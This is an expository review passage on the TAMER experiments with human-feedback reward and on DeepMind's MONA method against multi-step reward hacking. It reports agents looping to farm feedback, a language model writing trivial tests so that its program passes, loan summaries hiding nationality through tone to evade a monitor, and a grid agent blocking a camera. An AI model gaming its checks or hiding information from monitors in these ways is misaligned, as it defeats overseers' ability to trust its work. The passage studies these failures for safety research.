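Knox and Stone's first experiment reused the feedback of the nineteen people who had trained Mountain Car agents for the original TAMER study. They fitted one feedback model to each person's third run and didn't change it afterwards. A version of Sarsa(λ) that could search up to three steps ahead then used the model's predictions as its reward. It trained for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the goal, so 400 steps was the worst possible result. The scores come from the last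 500 episodes.

At γ = 1, all nineteen models led to the worst possible result on the trainer's task, and at γ = 0.99, eighteen did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted feedback per episode, which was its objective, at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with γ = 1, and each drove around roughly the same circuit until time ran out. The agents with γ = 1 had driven well at first, for varying lengths of time, and then quickly got worse, presumably because they had discovered a loop.

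Each feedback model stayed the same across discount factors, so the trainer's behavior can't explain the difference in results. But the trainers had taught a myopic agent, and people probably adapt their feedback to the agent they are training. Praising every good push works well with a myopic agent, and the trainer never sees the agent exploit that praise. A trainer who watched the car go in circles might have stopped praising it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a designer maximizes the long-run total of feedback meant for a myopic agent, but not whether people could teach a far-sighted agent directly.

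The fitted models may also have overvalued loops, because they learned only from steps that had received feedback. A real trainer would comment on only some steps in a long loop, but the models predict feedback for all of them.

### Training an agent that already looks ahead

In the second experiment, people trained agents that, from the start, used the discount factor being tested. The task was the small maze mentioned earlier, with 30 cells and a shortest path of 19 moves.

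The agents used an algorithm that Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER, after *value iteration*, a standard planning method. It learns a feedback model Ĥ as TAMER does, but treats the predictions as rewards and plans with them. For every cell s, the program stores a value V(s), its estimate of the return from there, and keeps updating it:

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

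Here s′ is the cell that action a leads to. (If an action could have several outcomes, the program would average V over them.) The robot then takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′). At γ = 0 the second term is zero, so the robot chooses actions as a TAMER agent does.

Suppose the model predicts +1 for stepping into the goal and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. After one update, the cell next to the goal has a value of 1. Later updates give the cell before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on back to the start, which is 19 moves from the goal and has a value of 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15. The robot can find the goal by always moving to the cell with the higher value, even though the model predicts 0 for every move but the last.

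VI-TAMER updated all 30 cells every 20 milliseconds, about 40 times per move, so the plan reflected new feedback within a few moves. A slow or inaccurate planner might have failed at high discount factors for reasons unrelated to the feedback. With a nearly perfect planner, differences between the groups should come from the objective.

Knox and Stone recruited the trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each trainer watched instructions, steered the robot to the goal three times and practiced training it. The real session ended when the robot reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. Trainers whose robots were in the best half received 25 percent more pay. After Knox and Stone removed unusable sessions, 10 trainers remained at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, and 7 each at 0.99 and 1.

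Success fell steadily as γ rose. The paper shows the rates only in a chart, but its p-values match 10 of 10 robots reaching the goal all five times at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9, and 1 of 7 at 1. The difference from γ = 0 was significant at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at 1 (p = 0.0006), but not at 0.7 (p = 0.44). The groups were too small to show whether 0.7 is somewhat worse than 0 or just as good.

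The balance of praise and punishment also fits the explanation. Each group had a cutoff in the ratio of positive to negative feedback. All trainers above it had robots that never reached the goal, and all trainers below it had robots that reached it at least once. The cutoff was lower at higher discount factors, so the further ahead the robot looked, the less praise a trainer could give relative to punishment if the robot was to reach the goal. Among trainers whose robots reached the goal at least once, the correlation between the discount factor γ and the trainer's ratio was −0.76. Knox and Stone think that high discount factors both made generous trainers fail and pushed the others to punish more.

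### How many trainers created a loop

The maze has only 30 cells, so Knox and Stone could check each finished feedback model for loops whose predicted feedback adds up to a positive total. They found at least one such loop in 35 of 42 models. Even among trainers who gave mostly negative feedback, half had created a model with one.

This figure differs across their publications. In the results section of their 2014 article, Knox and Stone repeat the count of 35 of 42, or 83.3 percent, but in its preview of the results they give 86.6 percent. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, their 2013 conference paper, gives 66.7 percent, which in the 2012 paper is the share of trainers whose feedback was mostly positive. The 86.6 and 66.7 percent figures are probably slips.

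The seven models without a positive circuit all came from groups with γ of 0.7 or higher, so all ten people who trained myopic robots had created at least one positive circuit. Their robots apparently still reached the goal every time. A perfect planner with γ = 1 would not have finished the task with any of those ten models.

### Sending the robot back to the start

In a third experiment, Knox and Stone made the task continuing, so the robot could still receive praise after reaching the goal. The trainers saw the same maze and received the same instructions.

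This time each group had 20 to 23 trainers, and the pattern was very different. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the goal five times within 300 steps, the highest rate of any group. At 0.9 it was 14 of 20, and at 1 it was 12 of 23. Designers normally avoid γ = 1 in continuing tasks, where the total reward can grow without limit. Only the difference between 0.99 and 1 came close to significance (p = 0.057). The groups with γ below 1 performed similarly, though with groups this small the experiment could easily miss a difference of ten or even twenty percentage points.

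The link between praise and failure also disappeared. In the groups with γ of 0.9 or less, trainers who gave a larger share of praise now tended to have robots that performed better. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first successful training of a non-myopic agent by live human feedback alone.

Even in a continuing task, an agent can earn more by looping than by reaching the goal if the way back earns little praise. In this maze, however, the trainers could praise the robot at every step, so each full round could earn a lot.

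### What the far-sighted robots had learned

If myopic and far-sighted robots learn equally well in the continuing version, looking ahead must have some other advantage to be worthwhile. Knox and Stone therefore tested the successful robots in situations their trainers might never have given feedback on.

In the first test, each robot started from each of ten cells that were off the best path and had 100 steps to reach the goal. Robots trained with higher discount factors succeeded more often, and 18 of the 19 trained with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten cells. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because robots with some discount factors may have entered these cells more often during training than robots with others.

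In the second test, the experimenters blocked the best path two cells before the goal and set the predicted feedback for moving into the obstacle to zero. With γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 robots found another way to the goal. Only one of 14 did at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at γ = 0.7 or 0.

This is good evidence that a myopic model stores the right moves but not their purpose. A high discount factor often isn't enough, since more than half of the robots with γ = 0.99 failed. Trainers' descriptions of their strategies suggest that some praised each correct step, which gives a planner little information about the goal.

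### When the agent can't plan everywhere

VI-TAMER could update every cell 40 times per move because there were only 30 cells. This would be impossible in Tetris or on a real robot, so a practical planner has to focus on states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone built such a planner, aVI-TAMER, which simulates 40-step routes from the robot's current cell and updates only the values along them. They compared it with VI-TAMER in the continuing maze, at γ = 0.99.

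The restricted planner did much worse than VI-TAMER. Robots using it took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER, and far fewer reached it ten times (p = 0.0001). The restricted planner also made fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt that this matters much. With four possible moves per cell, even four times as many updates would extend the exhaustive part of its search by less than one move.

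The proposed cause is again the trainers' praise. All values start at zero, and praise raises the values of cells that the planner updates often, which are mostly those near the robot. Distant cells stay at zero and so look worse. The robot therefore stays in the area it already knows, where the trainer can't give it feedback about the area around the goal.

A designer could start all values high, so that the robot favors unknown cells. The robot would then explore a lot, even trying moves that the trainer has just punished, and would seem to ignore the trainer. Knox and Stone suggest starting with an estimate of the average feedback instead, but they did not test this.

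Making the task continuing helped the restricted planner less, with overall results about the same in the continuing and episodic versions. Robots may have kept good behavior better in the continuing version. Of those that had found the shortest path early, 4 of 11 later got worse, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version (p = 0.09).

The results were similar in Mountain Car, where the learner also concentrated on states it had recently visited. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with the nineteen fixed feedback models, this time as a continuing task. Performance was significantly better than in the episodic version at every γ from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per episode at 0.99. But it still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7, and it was especially poor above 0.9. The best average, at γ = 0.7, was about 8 steps faster than the myopic agent's, but that difference could easily be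 chance (p = 0.25).

### Adding a pit

In the episodic maze, trainers could get even a far-sighted robot to the goal by punishing everything it did. To rule this out, Knox and Stone added a black pit closer to the start than the goal was.

Another experiment tested both planners in the episodic and continuing versions of the task, again at γ = 0.99, with 14 to 16 trainers in each group. VI-TAMER in the continuing version did best of the four groups. Far more robots reached the goal ten times with it than with VI-TAMER in the episodic version (p < 0.0001).

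In the episodic version, however, the restricted planner did better than the full one (p = 0.04 on the same measure). Knox and Stone suspect that the restricted planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. A bad objective does less harm if the agent pursues it poorly, so improving the planner without changing how the agent uses feedback may make the robot perform worse.

These experiments narrow the case for myopia, because they show that planning with human feedback can work. With γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 people successfully taught a robot. The clear failures come from high discount factors in episodic tasks, and from planners that can't consider the whole task. Knox and Stone therefore recommend that an agent either learn myopically or experience its task as continuing. For practical use they still prefer myopia, because most real tasks are too large to plan completely. They expect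 the greatest future gains from non-myopic learning, if someone can solve that problem.

The evidence for successful planning comes from one tiny maze in which the agent knew exactly what each move would do.

### MONA: myopic training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA, their myopic method for preventing multi-step reward hacking, mainly on language models. They wanted their agents to reach the goal only in ways that an overseer understands, whereas Knox and Stone were trying to get theirs to reach it at all.

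A MONA agent chooses the action with the highest

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. TAMER's Ĥ plays both roles with a single number.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning also used the program's reward to train the test-writing step, while MONA trained each step only on its own reward. Both methods otherwise used the same rewards.

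The ordinary agents learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a list-sorting problem, one agent repeated the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The ordinary agents scored higher in training than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The result was consistent over ten runs of each method.

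The experiment needed adjustments to work. Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, because it could already solve most of the problems and would have had little left to learn. A penalty for long programs probably also made the trivial solution more attractive. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that the model rarely tried to cheat in early versions of this task, so both training methods produced safe behavior. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can teach this trick and that MONA can prevent it, but not how often the trick would appear in normal use.

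The second experiment used the version of the loan task in which the model makes the decision itself, using only its own summary. In the data Farquhar and colleagues built, the applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA agents scored close to this limit. Ordinary agents scored higher, even though a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in their summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed. The ordinary agents had learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or colder tone depending on the applicant's nationality.

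In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The results were nearly the same, so the monitor had not caused the hidden hints. The follow-up suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly.

### Varying MONA's horizon

The third test, a grid world with a camera and boxes, comes closest to Knox and Stone's experiments because Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent looked. They used a hard limit instead of a discount factor. The agent counted all rewards up to the limit and ignored later ones. The limit ranged from one step, which is MONA, to the full 50 steps of an episode.

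The researchers calculated approval as the value of each state for an agent that pushes exactly one box into the hole, as intended. They added random noise to this value to imitate a less reliable overseer.

With a limit of one step and accurate approval, the agent never learned to block the camera. As the limit grew, it did so more often. When approval was noisy, the most short-sighted agents failed at the task, and agents had to look somewhat further ahead to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate limit gave good performance without cheating. The range of such limits was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes and thus more steps. In practice, a designer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest trick takes, so this range would be hard to find.

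Without any approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task at all, but it cheated less than it did with very noisy approval. This showed that a short lookahead kept the agent from planning to cheat and that accurate approval made it competent at the task.

These tests used exact planning. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a neural network in the same grid world, with ten runs per method, and found the same contrast. In a further test, they started with a network that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating. This suggests that MONA both makes an agent less likely to discover the trick and stops rewarding the trick once the agent knows it.

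However, this is not guaranteed in general. An agent can still take the first step of a trick if that step happens to earn a high immediate reward, and then exploit the opportunity.

### What MONA costs

A MONA agent usually collects less reward than an ordinary one because it doesn't try to maximize the total. This was intended in the loan task, where an agent could get a reward above 0.4 only by using the applicant's nationality. But a MONA agent would miss a legitimate strategy like Move 37 for the same reason.

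The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic agent acts optimally if the approval for an action is the expected return from the next state under the best policy. If the approval instead reflects what an expert would achieve from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because the expert's own choice is among the actions it compares. So the agent can outperform its overseer, but only through improvements that the overseer can recognize one step at a time.

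Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advise developers to try better monitoring first. It is hard to know when to switch, because developers who can see the cheating can often fix the reward, and those who can't see it have little evidence that MONA's benefits outweigh its drawback. The researchers would use MONA where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

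### How far the results apply to TAMER

Farquhar and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments as complementary work. The two methods have the same basic design, but they differ in ways that affect what the MONA results can say about TAMER:

| | TAMER | MONA experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A person who watches live | A language model with fixed instructions, or a computed value |
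| Task reward | Not used | Added to the approval |
| Timing | The program has to match delayed signals to actions | Each step gets its own score |
| Learning | Predict the feedback, then take the action with the highest prediction | Mostly, train a policy directly on the rewards |
| Outcomes | The trainer may wait to see them | The approval must not depend on them |

No human trainers took part, so the experiments can't show whether people's feedback is far-sighted enough, or what happens when trainers get tired or change their standards. The experiments do support the argument that a myopic agent has no incentive to set up later rewards, and they do so in cases much more complex than a maze.

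The follow-up also compares MONA with the usual way of tuning chatbots on human ratings. In that method, people typically rate one response at a time, and training raises the rating of each response. This already optimizes approval myopically. MONA also lets the agent learn from task rewards over a limited number of steps.

### An inconclusive test and a partial replication

Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment in which two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried various ways of coordinating, including hiding hints in their bids, but ended up bidding normally under both ordinary training and MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup. Since there was no stable cheating for MONA to prevent, the result isn't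 evidence for or against the method.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) independently checked the grid-world results using the original researchers' released data for neural networks. Ordinary agents cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. MONA agents never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. This confirms the published contrast, but Heath did not do a new full-scale run.

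Heath then replaced the exact approval with learned approval, which brings the setup closer to TAMER. One model predicted how likely an action was to be part of the intended behavior, and another predicted how likely it was to be part of cheating. The difference between the two predictions was the approval. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

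Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that mostly fails at the task has hardly had a chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.
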